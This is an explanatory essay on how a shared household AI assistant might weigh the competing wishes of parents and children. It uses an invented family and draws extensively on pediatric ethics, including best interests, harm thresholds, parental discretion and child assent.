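# How household AI assistants should handle conflicts between parents and children

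## Why is a family with children hard for one AI assistant to serve?

A household assistant is an AI system that several family members use, through a shared device such as a kitchen speaker or through linked accounts on their own phones. It answers questions about homework and dinner and keeps the family calendar, and newer versions remember what family members told them and act on it. Some of these users are minors, usually meaning they are under 18. A child may tell the assistant something a parent would want to know, or ask it for something a parent has forbidden, and the assistant has to respond. Doctors and nurses who treat children have worked in much the same position for decades.

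### What families have at home in late 2026

Smart speakers are the familiar form of household AI assistant. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa+ lead the home assistant market, according to Roepel (2026), in *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus*. Older speakers mostly waited for a command. According to Axios' *AI moves into family life*, newer ones can remember conversations, infer a household's patterns and adapt to individual family members. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, may also enter the market. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that the company's first device will be a screen-free speaker for the home.

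Families can also use an assistant on their phones, where each person signs in to an app and the company links the accounts. In a Google family group, one adult, called the family manager, creates the group, chooses which services to share and runs the parental controls on the children's supervised accounts. The family manager can also let a second parent help manage those accounts. More generally, the person who set up the assistant and pays for it, usually a parent, is called the account holder. Some companies also have a separate product for young people, such as ChatGPT for Teens.

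Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, use "AI agent" for a generative model that can memorize context and make decisions on its own. In September, Shane (2026) announced in *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* that Google Labs was expanding its experimental CC agent to groups, beginning with households. CC has its own Google account, and up to six people can share school emails, calendar invitations and receipts with it, as Oberoi (2026) explains in *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern*. CC sorts this material, writes one Daily Brief for the whole family and puts the dates on a family calendar. It can fill out a permission slip or an activity registration form, but it will not submit a form or a payment by itself. Its memory grows as the family uses it.

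Each member of the group chooses what to share with CC, which protects that member more than it protects everyone else in the house. A parent who forwards every email from school adds whatever the school wrote about a child to the shared memory, even if the child has typed nothing.

CC is still an experiment with a waitlist, and many families use AI in a less organized way. Axios retells a New Yorker profile of an Ohio mother who, like her two teenage daughters, talked to an AI system of her own. She confided in Alexa, one daughter talked regularly to ChatGPT, and the other briefly opened up to Tomo, a mental health chatbot. At the other extreme, Jesse Genet, a former startup chief executive with a blended family of seven children, uses AI agents to shop for groceries, help run the homeschooling schedule and handle legal and financial paperwork.

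### How many parents and children use AI

Lurie Children's, a Chicago children's hospital, surveyed 1,004 American parents in April 2026 for *AI and Parenting* and found that 81% had used AI for some parenting task. Of those, 43% used it weekly and 15% daily. The most common use was health or medical information, at 53%, just ahead of meal planning and grocery lists.

The most useful figures on teenagers come from the Pew Research Center, because it surveyed parents and teenagers from the same homes, 1,458 pairs in all, in autumn 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots, about 30% use them every day, and about 12% have used them for emotional support or advice. Only 51% of the parents said that their teenager uses chatbots, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*.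 This suggests that in at least roughly 13 of every 100 homes, a teenager uses a chatbot without the parent knowing.

Many younger children use chatbots too. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 67% use chatbots, as do 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Overall AI use is 86%, but that counts reading the AI summary at the top of a search page. Among the children who use any AI, 57% have asked it about their health or body and 37% have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

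In the same survey, 78% of the children who use AI do so on their own device and 26% on a shared family device, though the shared figure rises to 37% among those aged 9 to 12. Only 1% named a voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri as the AI they use most. For now, then, a household assistant will mostly reach children through a phone or tablet rather than a smart speaker.

There is little data on children under nine. In the Lurie survey, parents whose children use AI reported an average starting age of ten. But children start using devices earlier. When Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed parents of children aged 12 and under, 68% said their child uses a tablet and 61% said their child uses a smartphone.

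### One principal or several

The term "principal" comes from economics, where it means someone who hands a job to an agent. An AI assistant's principal is a person whose instructions and interests it has the job of serving. Serving a single adult user is fairly simple because her instructions are usually a fair guide to her interests.

Developers train today's models almost entirely to serve a single user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this assumption through the training process, starting with the format of the data. A training conversation has three fixed slots, for standing instructions, "the user" and the assistant. If two people speak, the software pastes both people's messages into the user slot, with their names as ordinary text. Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers, which teaches it one pattern of response to whatever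 is in that slot. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's preferences between answers steer the model, and developers typically reduce those preferences to a single number, the reward. None of these steps gives the model a separate record of who wants what or who may see what.

With one principal, every possible action *a* has a value *u*(*a*), and the assistant picks the action with the highest value. With two principals there are two value functions, which may rank different actions highest. Suppose a mother wants to hear about something and her daughter wants it to stay private. Telling scores 1 for the mother and 0 for the daughter, and silence scores 0 and 1, so the totals are tied. If the mother's wishes have a weight of *w* and the daughter's a weight of 1 − *w*, telling wins exactly when *w* is greater than one half. The decision depends entirely on *w*, which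 neither person's wishes determine. Yang and colleagues therefore treat such weights as something that has to come from outside the model, together with firm rules on whose instruction prevails and who may see which information.

Without a rule of that kind, they warn, a model may side with whoever words a request most assertively or appears most often. In a family, that could be the parent who gives orders all day or the teenager who types for three hours every night. Their test cases come from offices, where a chief executive outranks an engineer. A family has no such simple ranking, since a 15-year-old may have little say over her curfew but a good deal over who reads her diary.

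AI companies publish rules that rank instructions. OpenAI's "chain of command" assigns levels of authority to instructions from the company, outside developers and users, and its models should give priority to the higher level. Under Anthropic's rules, its Claude models take instructions from three kinds of principals: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the models, and the end users. Ranking these levels helps when a company's rule conflicts with a customer's request. But a mother and her daughter are both users, so the levels alone don't determine whose instruction comes first.

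There are reasons to break the tie by making the account holder the only principal. She agreed to the terms, she pays, she has a parent's authority, and a product with one boss is simpler to build. But the other parent normally has authority too, and may not have been the one who set up the speaker. The children also use the assistant or live with it. "The unit of impact is often the family, not the individual users," Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Axios.

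Serving someone involves both following their instructions and looking after their interests, and these conflict more often for a child than for an adult. An eight-year-old who demands one more game at midnight on a school night has given a clear instruction, but following it is probably bad for him. An assistant can count his interests in full while giving his instructions only partial weight. People disagree about how much weight a child's instructions should get at different ages and for different decisions.

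### The Doyles

An invented family makes these disagreements easier to follow. The Doyles have one assistant, which runs on a kitchen speaker, a shared tablet and the family's phones. Five parties have a stake in how it behaves:

- Karen, the mother, bought the speaker, set up the accounts and pays the monthly bill. She is the account holder.
- Paul, the father, lives in the same house and has the same legal authority over the children. He uses an account that Karen linked to hers, and he has never opened the settings.
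- Beth is 15. She has her own phone and her own login, which Karen supervises, and she talks to the assistant most evenings in her room.
- Owen is 8. He has no phone. He shouts at the speaker and borrows the tablet.
- The company runs the assistant. It decides what the system remembers, which conversations a parent can open and which settings exist in the first place.

Karen, Paul, Beth and Owen are all principals, though unequal ones. The company is harder to classify. It would also be a principal in Anthropic's usage, and it has more power over the assistant than anyone in the house. It has its own interests too, since it wants Karen to keep paying, Beth to keep using the assistant, and no lawsuits. Sometimes there are two companies, one that trains the model and another that sells the speaker. People outside the family, such as the friends whose troubles Beth describes to the assistant,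 are not its principals, but what it remembers and repeats can still hurt them.

Beth and Owen differ in privacy as well as age. Anyone in the kitchen can hear what Owen asks, while Beth uses the assistant in private. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told Axios that an AI device in open use in the kitchen is different from a chatbot that a child uses "privately in their bedroom".

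### Three things to disagree about

Some conflicts are about what the assistant tells each family member. One night, Beth asks it why her heart races before school and whether that is normal. The next morning Karen, who has noticed that something is wrong, asks the assistant through the kitchen speaker what Beth has been worrying about. Both requests are reasonable, but Karen wants information that Beth would rather keep private.

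Other conflicts are about who gives permission. Beth forwards the form for a weekend climbing course and asks the assistant to complete it, but the form needs a parent's agreement. Paul said yes in the car. Karen, whose account it is, said no to a similar course last year and has not heard about this one. Nobody is hiding anything, but it is unclear whose agreement is enough, and whether Beth's own wish to go counts for anything beyond starting the process.

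Some conflicts are about what is good for the child. Paul tells the assistant to wake Owen at half past five for spelling practice, six days a week, until the school's spelling contest. Owen tells it that he is tired and hates spelling. Everyone knows the facts and accepts that a parent may set an eight-year-old's bedtime and homework. It is unclear whether the plan is good for Owen, and whether an assistant should judge that at all.

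Real cases often mix these arguments. If Beth asks for help booking a counselor, the Doyles could argue about whether her parents should hear of it, whether she can book alone, and whether counseling is what she needs. It still helps to separate the arguments, because settling one doesn't settle the others. Even if a setting let Karen read all of Beth's chats, the family would still have to decide whether Beth may make the appointment.

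### Why pediatrics is the comparison

A pediatrician's patient is the child, but the parents usually choose the doctor, book the visit, arrange the payment and give permission for treatment. The doctor owes care to the child and honest dealing to the parents, and must provide both when Beth wants to talk alone and Karen wants to know what she said. All three kinds of conflict come up in ordinary clinics, and clinicians have had to work out answers that apply across families, in law, in professional rules and in studies of what happens when the rules change. Some of those answers will not transfer to an assistant, which is not a clinician, but the subject matter overlaps. Health was the most common reason for parents in the Lurie survey to consult AI, and more children had asked AI about health and the body than about any other personal matter Common Sense Media included in its questions.

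## When may a clinician override a parent?

An adult patient decides about her own treatment. Under American law, a doctor commits battery by treating her without informed consent, which is legally valid permission from someone who understands the choice. A nine-year-old cannot give that permission, so someone else must give it for him, and under the law that is nearly always his parents. Some older teenagers can make certain decisions for themselves, but for younger children the dispute is over how far the parents' authority goes and who may override it.

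### Why parents decide by default

Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, gives four reasons for deferring to parents by default. Most parents care about their children and know them better than outsiders do. They can also better weigh one family member's interests against another's, since a decision about one child often burdens the child's siblings. Parents should be free to pass on their own values. And families need some freedom from intrusion to function.

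American courts give this authority great weight. Salter (2026), in *Between Patient, Parent and Provider*, quotes Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who in 2000 called parents' interest in the care, custody and control of their children "perhaps the oldest of the fundamental liberty interests" that the Supreme Court recognizes. But under a doctrine called *parens patriae*, the state can act as a substitute parent to protect a child's life or health, and it can also require school attendance and restrict child labor.

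Different reasons for parental authority support different amounts of it. Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023), in *How should we decide how to treat the child*, distinguish knowing a child from knowing what is best for him. A father may know how his son reacts when a needle frightens him but not how well a drug controls inflammation. If parents have authority because they know best, their claim weakens whenever a doctor plainly knows more. But if they have it because families should be free to live by their own values, they keep it even when they are somewhat wrong.

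Salter also separates guidance principles, for choosing well, from intervention principles, for deciding when an outsider may take the choice away. A parent can therefore be entitled to make a decision even if she makes it less well than she should.

### The case of Jaylen

One of Salter's teaching cases shows why that distinction matters. Jaylen is nine and has had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, for two years. Conventional drugs have not controlled it. His specialist, Dr. Osei, recommends infliximab, an antibody drug that suppresses part of the immune system. Jaylen's parents agreed at first, then read about the long-term risks of immune suppression and changed their minds. They want to try a naturopath's elimination diet, although nobody has published evidence that it works for Crohn's disease.

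Dr. Osei thinks Jaylen runs a real risk of worsening disease, poor growth and a hospital stay if he stays on the diet, but accepts that he is in no immediate danger. Jaylen's parents are warm and clearly devoted to him. Jaylen says he hates his stomach problems because they make it hard to play soccer with his friends.

Salter put the case to her audience as an open question. Pediatric ethicists have at least four ways of answering it.

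### The best-interests standard

Under the best-interests standard, whoever decides for a child should choose the option that serves that child best. Diekema quotes a definition by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock: "acting so as to promote maximally the good of the individual." The decision-maker has to weigh each option's benefits to the child against its risks and burdens, then pick the one with the greatest net benefit.

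English judges consider a child's welfare in the widest sense, including social and psychological welfare as well as health. So Jaylen's soccer counts, as does the distress of starting a treatment his parents oppose.

On these facts, infliximab is probably in the child's best interests. The risk to immunity that worries the parents counts against the drug, but the diet has no demonstrated benefit to weigh against the damage Dr. Osei expects. If best interests is also the test for overriding parents, a court could order the drug.

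Diekema thinks the best-interests standard is the wrong test for deciding when to override a parent. Clinicians can apply it easily when a safe treatment will prevent a death, but less easily when parents decline surgery for a cleft lip. It also depends on values. Parents who are Jehovah's Witnesses may believe that a blood transfusion would deprive their child of salvation, and a court that appeals to best interests still has to decide whose idea of the child's good to follow. Doctors tend to consider only a child's medical interests.

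Diekema's most persuasive objection is that nobody requires parents to do what is best for their children outside medicine. The law doesn't make them pay for college. He points out that taking his children along in the car to get his morning coffee exposes them to a measurable risk and is certainly not in their best interest, yet few people would say he has to stay home.

### The harm principle and its eight conditions

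Diekema's alternative starts from John Stuart Mill's argument that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. For parents, this means that the state should step in only when their decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm compared with the other options, so a second-best choice should stand. Diekema sets out eight conditions that must all hold before clinicians consider asking the state to force treatment on a child, and Dr. Osei would struggle to meet several of them.

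| Diekema's condition | Jaylen's case |
|---|---|
| 1. The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. | Probably, if poor growth is a real prospect |
| 2. The harm is imminent. | No |
| 3. The refused treatment is necessary to prevent the harm. | Unclear until Dr. Osei has gone through the other treatments |
| 4. The refused treatment has proven efficacy. | Yes |
| 5. The treatment does not itself carry a significant risk of serious harm, and its balance of benefits and burdens is much better than that of the parents' choice. | Probably, though infliximab raises the risk of serious infection |
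| 6. No less intrusive option, more acceptable to the parents, would prevent the harm. | Not established: a short trial of the diet with regular tests might do |
| 7. The state would intervene in all similar cases. | Only if every family refusing the drug at this stage would face the same response |
| 8. Most parents would agree that the intervention is reasonable. | Doubtful while Jaylen is stable |

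So the diet continues for now. When harm is not imminent, Diekema wants clinicians to postpone state action and keep working with the parents. The requirement of imminent harm is still hard to apply to a chronic illness, because slow damage may not look urgent on any particular day.

The conditions are easily met when parents refuse a transfusion that would save their child's life. It makes no difference whether they refuse for religious reasons or because they fear contaminated blood, since the danger to the child is the same. A harder case was Colin Newmark, a boy in Delaware with a cancer called Burkitt's lymphoma. His parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused chemotherapy that offered him less than a 40% chance of survival. Diekema estimates that the refusal raised his risk of death from 60% to 100%. The Delaware Supreme Court still sided with the parents, because the treatment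 was so toxic and so likely to fail. Diekema allows that others might weigh the treatment's benefit differently, but thinks the court was right to consider it.

### The zone of parental discretion

*The zone of parental discretion* (Gillam, 2016) offers a tool for the same disagreements, starting with what the parents want. The zone covers choices that are not the best for the child but are good enough to leave to the parents. It ends where a choice would probably cause the child significant harm.

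Suppose someone could score every option by how well it serves Jaylen. Let *b* be the best option's score, *p* the score of the parents' choice, and *h* the score below which an option is seriously harmful. Under a best-interests test, an outsider may intervene whenever *p* is less than *b*, while a harm threshold requires *p* to be less than *h*. The zone of parental discretion runs from *h* up to *b*, roughly as Diekema describes it in *New Ethical Guidance on Pediatric Decision Making*. Nobody can measure these scores, and clinicians and parents often disagree about where *h* lies.

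Clinicians using the tool must also consider the harm that overriding the parents would do. Teaching slides from the University of Alberta (2018) break the tool into five questions. What do the parents want? How would that affect the child? Does that effect amount to probable significant harm? How would resisting or overriding the parents affect the child? Would that be worse than the harm from the parents' choice?

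*Decision-making at the borderline of viability* (Gillam, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017) applies this to a premature birth. The parents did not want intensive care for a baby who might arrive at 23 weeks of pregnancy, but agreed to it when labor resumed at 24 weeks. The consultant said he would have overruled them if they had kept refusing. Gillam compares a short life in palliative care that the parents support with months of painful intensive care that they do not. On the facts she had, she concludes that clinicians are not "sure enough" that the parents' decision is "bad enough" for the child.

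In the same article, the neonatologist Dominic Wilkinson argues that parents' wishes should guide treatment if a baby has a 50% to 90% chance of death or profound disability despite intensive care. He thinks doctors should usually treat if the risk is lower and usually should not if it is higher. Two imaginary babies of the same gestational age can fall on different sides of the 50% threshold. A well-grown girl has a 33% chance of a poor outcome, so doctors should usually treat her, but a small boy has a 71% chance, so his parents' wishes should guide treatment.

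Nobody has drawn such a line for Jaylen. His treatment would involve repeated infusions, so a hospital that overrode his parents would have to do so more than once. A few closely monitored weeks on the diet probably fall inside the zone, but another year on it while his growth falls behind probably does not.

### Constrained parental autonomy

Lainie Friedman Ross, a pediatrician and philosopher, gives families more discretion. Under her model, constrained parental autonomy, parents may compromise one child's best interests for the family's sake as long as they secure every child's basic needs. As Diekema summarizes it, this condition rules out abuse, neglect and exploitation, and requires parents to provide the goods, skills, liberties and opportunities that a child needs to become an adult who can plan a life.

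Suppose instead that Jaylen's infusion clinic is four hours away and his mother would lose her job because of the trips. Under a strict best-interests standard, her job matters only to the extent that losing it would hurt Jaylen. Ross would let the parents also consider what the job means for the rest of the family, as long as they didn't sacrifice Jaylen's basic health.

Ross also differs from Diekema on timing. She has argued elsewhere that the state may intervene when a refusal puts a child at high risk of serious illness and the treatment is proven and likely to succeed. As Diekema describes it, her argument does not require the harm to be imminent. If Dr. Osei became confident that Jaylen would stop growing within the year, Ross's test might permit intervention even though Diekema's second condition was still unmet.

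Ross's model has troubling results in other cases. It would let parents make a competent 14-year-old donate bone marrow to a sibling after he has refused, partly because parents may shape the person he is becoming. In *Children, Families, and Health Care Decision Making*, a review of the book in which Ross sets out the model, the philosopher John Mullen (writing as JDM, 2000) argues that she needs a list of specific children's rights to block conclusions like this. *Family interests and medical decisions for children* adds that parents usually decide what the family's interests are. A parent who appeals to them may simply be appealing to her own wishes.

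### Best interests or a harm threshold?

American clinicians and judges tend to follow the harm principle, according to *Is 'best interests' the right standard* (2019). In England, a judge hearing a dispute over a child's treatment decides what is best for the child and doesn't first have to find that the parents' choice would be harmful.

The parents of Charlie Gard challenged that rule. Charlie was a baby with a rare, progressive genetic disease, and his doctors believed he could not meaningfully recover. His parents wanted another treatment and argued that the court could stop them only if their choice would cause him significant harm. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument, the hospital withdrew treatment, and Charlie died. Similar arguments have failed since, but Bridgeman (2024) reports in *Rights of the Child or Parental Authority in Children's Medical Treatment Cases?* that they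 have inspired provisions in bills before Parliament.

Archard and colleagues' best argument for the English rule is that a harm threshold can't settle who chooses between two treatments when neither is seriously harmful. The threshold leaves the choice to parents only if we already presume that parents should decide, and it would leave the choice to doctors if we presumed in their favor instead. Mill offers little support for a presumption in favor of parents, because the liberty he defended was a person's liberty over his own life. He complained that people treated a man's children as if they were literally a part of him.

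They also deny that "harm" is any clearer than "best interests." Philosophers usually define a harm as a setback to someone's interests, so both standards depend on the concept of interests, and a harm threshold also requires judging how large a setback is significant. They argue that in an English hospital, such a threshold would force doctors to accuse loving parents of harming their child in order to get a hearing. It would also let parents insist on treatments that do a child neither harm nor good, such as continued life support for a baby who can feel nothing, even when every doctor involved thought them pointless.

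Supporters of a harm threshold can answer some of these criticisms. Archard and colleagues quote Wilkinson, who agrees that the threshold is no less vague than best interests but defends it on other grounds. Diekema accepted in 2004 that "significant" and "serious" need interpretation, but he objected that the best interests standard has clinicians ask the wrong question. He also gives reasons for starting with parents that don't depend on their knowing more, such as a family's need for freedom from intrusion. Birchley (2016), in *The harm threshold and parents’ obligation to benefit their children*, takes the English side of the argument further, holding that any rights parents have depend on their duty to benefit the child.

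The two sides disagree partly because they have different cases in mind. Diekema writes about parents who refuse treatment, where overriding them means forcing something on the child's body. Archard and colleagues write mainly about parents who demand treatment that clinicians think is wrong, where giving way means doctors must act against their own judgment. A harm threshold is much more attractive when parents refuse treatment, as Jaylen's do, than when they demand it.

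American ethicists have also moved closer together. Saint Louis University's *SLU Ethicists, Leading Scholars Publish Guidance for Parents, Physicians Making Medical Decisions* describes recommendations published in 2023 by 17 scholars, including Diekema, Ross and Loretta Kopelman, a longtime defender of the best-interests standard. They agreed that clinicians should recommend what best serves the child's health, while parents may balance health against other obligations. They also agreed that clinicians should turn to the state only when gentler measures have failed and the parents' decision either puts the child at real risk of grave harm soon or leaves the child's basic interests unmet. The basic-interests condition would cover slow damage like Jaylen's. The recommendations cover children from infancy through primary school, and the group left open whether they suit teenagers.

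Lawyers and ethicists disagree about how much a change of standard would matter in England. The barrister Victoria Butler-Cole expects judgments to change little, because doctors rarely go to court unless they feel strongly that the parents' plan is wrong. The ethicist Giles Birchley thinks the change could be radical and might even give clinicians more control than they have now.

### What clinicians do in intensive care

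*‘Best interests’ in paediatric intensive care* (Birchley, Gooberman-Hill and colleagues, 2017) examines how the English standard works in practice. It draws on 39 interviews about three intensive care units: 14 with parents, 10 with doctors, 8 with nurses and 7 with members of hospital ethics committees. The parents' children were under four and had spent more than four days in intensive care during the previous two years. The interviews lasted between 40 minutes and three hours, and the researchers sorted the responses into themes.

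Most participants wanted clinicians and parents to share decisions, but they meant different things by it. All the parents wanted the focus to be on the child alone, and felt that when a child's life was at stake, families should be able to decide for themselves. Some clinicians also gave weight to the parents' interests, especially when the child had little chance of recovery, because the parents would have to live with the decision.

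In practice, clinicians tried to persuade parents, starting with technical information. If the parents of a very sick child still disagreed, the clinicians described their plan in terms the parents might find easier to accept. If that failed, they gave a starker account and then waited. Several said that parents changed their minds once they could see the child getting worse. One nurse observed that a baby in ordinary clothes could look better to his parents even though his treatment had not changed.

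Most of the parents accepted this persuasion, and some knew they had little real choice. One father said the important thing about his consultant's approach was that "it seems like a choice."

Clinicians avoided the courts, which they found slow, divisive and inconsistent. Birchley and colleagues think clinicians can be too reluctant to go to court. If they won't go and the parents won't agree to stop a burdensome treatment, the child stays on it until his condition worsens enough to end the disagreement.

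The sample is small and probably skewed toward people willing to talk about a painful time. The researchers wrote to 131 parents and got 14 interviews, only two of which concerned a child who had died. The findings also can't show which standard clinicians really follow. Doctors who give way to parents may be applying a harm threshold without naming it. They may also believe, as Archard and colleagues suggest, that keeping the parents' trust is itself good for the child.

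### From talk to court

Clinicians usually try several things before they ask anyone to overrule a parent. The order varies, and they can skip steps or repeat them.

The first is more conversation. Dr. Osei could find out exactly what Jaylen's parents fear about infliximab, ask Jaylen what he thinks, and offer a short trial of the diet. Everyone would agree in advance on the blood tests and growth measurements, and on what result would end the trial. Such an agreement can still go wrong. Straka and Christakou (2026), in *Fundamental Principles of Bioethics and Their Implementation*, describe a composite case in which doctors put a baby on a heart-lung machine for a fixed trial. When the trial failed, the parents said they had never fully understood that treatment might stop, and the staff's notes were inconsistent about what everyone had promised.

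A second opinion helps most when the disagreement is about facts. Jaylen's parents may trust another specialist who has no stake in the first recommendation. A second opinion helps less if either side keeps looking until someone agrees with it. One English judge has warned families against "scouring the world" for a sympathetic expert.

Some hospitals have an ethics committee, which usually includes clinicians and people from outside medicine. It can check that the medical team has considered every option and judged the situation fairly. It normally gives advice and does not make the decision itself.

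In mediation, an independent person helps the two sides talk but cannot impose a result. Lindsey and Francis (2025), in *Compromise, coercion, and delay*, interviewed 30 people about mediation in medical disputes, 17 of whom had experience of children's cases. Only one interviewee was a family member who had been through mediation. In the accounts they collected, the parties most often reached no agreement. Sometimes the family accepted the doctors' view, or both sides settled practical questions such as when and where treatment would end. The rarest result was a new plan, such as putting a child back on a ventilator if he got worse, but only for 48 hours before a review.

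Nobody described a mediation in which the clinicians accepted the family's plan. Lindsey and Francis found little evidence of coercion, or of agreements that compromised the child's best interests, although mediation could cause delay. But they judged whether an agreement compromised those interests partly by what a court would probably have ordered, and courts usually agree with the hospital. By that measure, an agreement will usually look sound even if only the parents gave way.

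Involving child protection is a more serious step, because it treats the parents' conduct as possible neglect. The Canadian Paediatric Society's *Medical neglect* lists conduct by parents, such as refusing an effective treatment in favor of an unproven one, and failings by clinicians, such as not considering the full range of options. Dr. Osei should rule out the clinicians' failings before reporting anyone.

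In the United States, the state can take temporary custody of a child to authorize treatment. Diekema says it should use the least intrusive measure that works, and the child can usually stay at home. In England, the hospital can ask the High Court to declare which treatment is in the child's best interests, without accusing the parents of neglect. In an emergency, English doctors may give life-saving treatment first and go to court once the child is stable.

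### When two parents disagree

All four approaches are harder to use when parents disagree, as they often do. Straka and Christakou describe a two-year-old with a severe neuromuscular disease whose doctors propose a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe for long-term ventilation. One parent thinks it would prolong his suffering, while the other sees it as a way to bring him home.

When parents disagree with each other, a harm threshold is little use unless one parent's choice is clearly dangerous. The threshold protects parents' joint decisions from outsiders, and these parents have not made one. If they can't agree, a judge has to choose between them. Diekema rejects best interests as the test for overriding parents but accepts that courts may use it in custody disputes.

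Waiting for parents to agree can also favor one of them. In another of Straka and Christakou's cases, one parent of a six-year-old with a devastating brain injury wants to stop invasive treatment and the other insists that it continue. If the team continues treatment until the parents agree, the parent who wants it gets it, even though no one has decided that it is right. Where there is time, clinicians can use the same conversations and mediation as in other disputes. A trial with a fixed review date at least prevents treatment from continuing indefinitely without a decision.

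One parent's permission is generally enough for routine care. A doctor can treat an ear infection, for example, without calling the other parent. But if the doctor knows that the other parent objects to a serious treatment that isn't urgent, it is prudent to wait until the parents agree or a court rules.

When parents are separated, a clinician needs to know what authority each one has. American courts distinguish physical custody, which concerns where the child lives, from legal custody, which covers major decisions. Parents with joint legal custody both have a say in medical care, even if the child lives mainly with one of them. A court order may require them to agree on major treatment, or give one of them the final decision. A parent with sole legal custody normally decides alone. The details vary by state and by order.

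In England, parents who have parental responsibility usually keep it after a divorce. Either can act alone in most matters, but a few disputed procedures, including non-medical circumcision, require both parents' agreement or a court order. In both countries, a stepparent usually has no authority to consent unless a parent or a court has granted it, even if the stepparent provides much of the child's daily care. The adult who brings the child to the clinic may therefore be unable to approve the treatment, and staff may have to read the custody order to find out who can.

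## How much say does the child have in pediatric care?

Jaylen, the nine-year-old with Crohn's disease, has told his doctor that he hates missing soccer. His opinion has no legal force. If his parents agree to infliximab, the hospital can give it to him over his objections, and if they refuse, his consent doesn't make the treatment lawful. American pediatricians still think Dr. Osei should ask him what he wants, and by the time he is 15 his answer may count for much more.

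### Consent, permission and assent

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) calls a parent's agreement to a child's treatment "parental permission," which differs from the informed consent an adult patient gives. The doctor owes the parent the same full explanation, but permission exists to protect the child's welfare rather than the parent's autonomy, as Spriggs explains in *Children and bioethics* (2023). A judge can therefore override a parent's refusal in cases where a competent adult could refuse treatment for herself.

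Assent is the child's own agreement, which doctors seek even where the law lets the parents decide. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) Committee on Bioethics made seeking assent official policy in *Informed Consent, Parental Permission, and Assent in Pediatric Practice* (1995), ten years after the physician William Bartholome presented the first draft. The AAP revised the policy in 2016 alongside a longer technical report, *Informed Consent in Decision-Making in Pediatric Practice* (2016). The revision kept the principle that patients should take part in decisions to a degree that matches their development, according to Healio's *AAP statement recognizes youths’ input in medical decision-making* (2016).

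The 2016 documents also gave parents more discretion by suggesting that pediatricians override parents' choices only when they cross a threshold of harm. In *Reasons to Amplify the Role of Parental Permission in Pediatric Treatment*, Navin and Wasserman welcome this but think the AAP still understates how much informed and voluntary parental involvement matters.

### What happens in an assent conversation

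The 1995 statement divides the conversation into four parts. Dr. Osei would start by helping Jaylen understand his illness at a nine-year-old's level, perhaps by explaining that his body's defenses are attacking his gut by mistake. Next, Dr. Osei would tell him what to expect: a needle in the arm, a couple of hours in a chair, and another visit two weeks later. The third part is to find out what Jaylen has understood and why he is reacting as he is, including whether anyone is pressuring him. Only then would Dr. Osei ask whether Jaylen is willing to go ahead.

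The statement also rules out asking for a child's view without intending to weigh it seriously. If treatment will go ahead whatever the child wants, the adults should tell him so. Suppose Owen Doyle, who is eight, has appendicitis. If the surgeon asks whether he would like an operation, he may say no, and she will operate anyway. It is better for her to tell him that he needs the operation tonight, and then ask whether he wants Karen or Paul to walk with him to the operating room, because she can follow his answer to that smaller question.

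Under the 1995 statement, a child's refusal carries considerable weight when the treatment isn't essential or can safely wait. Under the stricter *Pediatric Decision Making*, part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors and parents should respect a child's refusal unless immediate treatment is essential to save life or avert serious, irreversible harm. Read literally, that would let a five-year-old refuse most vaccinations. Hardly any pediatrician works that way, and Spriggs notes that pediatricians routinely treat young children who object. She distinguishes an adolescent's deliberate objection from the crying of an infant, who will cry at almost anything unpleasant. Both deserve moral consideration, but the adolescent's objection is likely to weigh more.

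Spriggs also draws on an account of assent by Navin and Wasserman. They define a preference as an at least somewhat stable desire that the child communicates, and hold that such preferences always have some moral weight. Treating a child against his preference may be right, but something is still lost, and the adults owe him an apology or an expression of regret.

Medical research has stricter rules because a study mainly serves future patients. Researchers may override a young child's objection only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the study offers an important benefit the child can't get elsewhere. Much of the writing on assent concerns research, and its conclusions don't always fit a child who needs treatment.

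### Why ask a child who can't decide?

Sibley, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *Developing a new justification for assent*, reject the three usual reasons for seeking a child's assent. One appeals to children's rights. They argue that a right to decide depends on competence, which a child who can only assent lacks by definition, so the appeal to rights needs further argument.

Another answer is that the child's view is evidence of what is good for him. Sibley and colleagues object that concern for children's best interests is why adults take decisions away from them. This objection seems weak. Only Jaylen knows how bad the cramps are and how much he dreads the needle, so even if his parents are the right people to decide, they will decide worse if nobody asks him.

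The most popular answer is to respect the child's developing autonomy, so that a partly autonomous child is owed partial respect. Sibley and colleagues think that autonomy and respect are all or nothing. On their view, doctors should ask for a child's consent if his choice is autonomous, and otherwise there is no autonomous decision to respect. They add that adults who can overrule a child's decision aren't respecting it, even in part. But adults can give a child's view some weight without letting it decide the matter, as Navin and Wasserman's account of preferences allows.

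Sibley and colleagues give two reasons to involve a child in decisions about his care. First, parents are responsible for teaching him how to make decisions, and a clinician who involves him supports that teaching. Second, he has moral worth now, whatever he is able to decide, and listening to him is a way to recognize it. They conclude that the value lies in asking for his view rather than in his answer.

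That conclusion invites the objection that assent is an empty ritual, because if the child's answer doesn't matter, a researcher can record it and do what she had already planned. *Why children's research assent matters* collects evidence that adults sometimes don't even ask. According to parents, up to a third of school-aged children had no part in the decision to join a randomized trial. Some children reported feeling unable to say no or not knowing they were in a study. In ordinary care, too, efforts to share decisions have concentrated on parents, and clinicians often overlook adolescents with cancer even in end-of-life conversations, according to *The Ethical Complexity of Medical Decision Making in the Adolescent Oncology Patient*.

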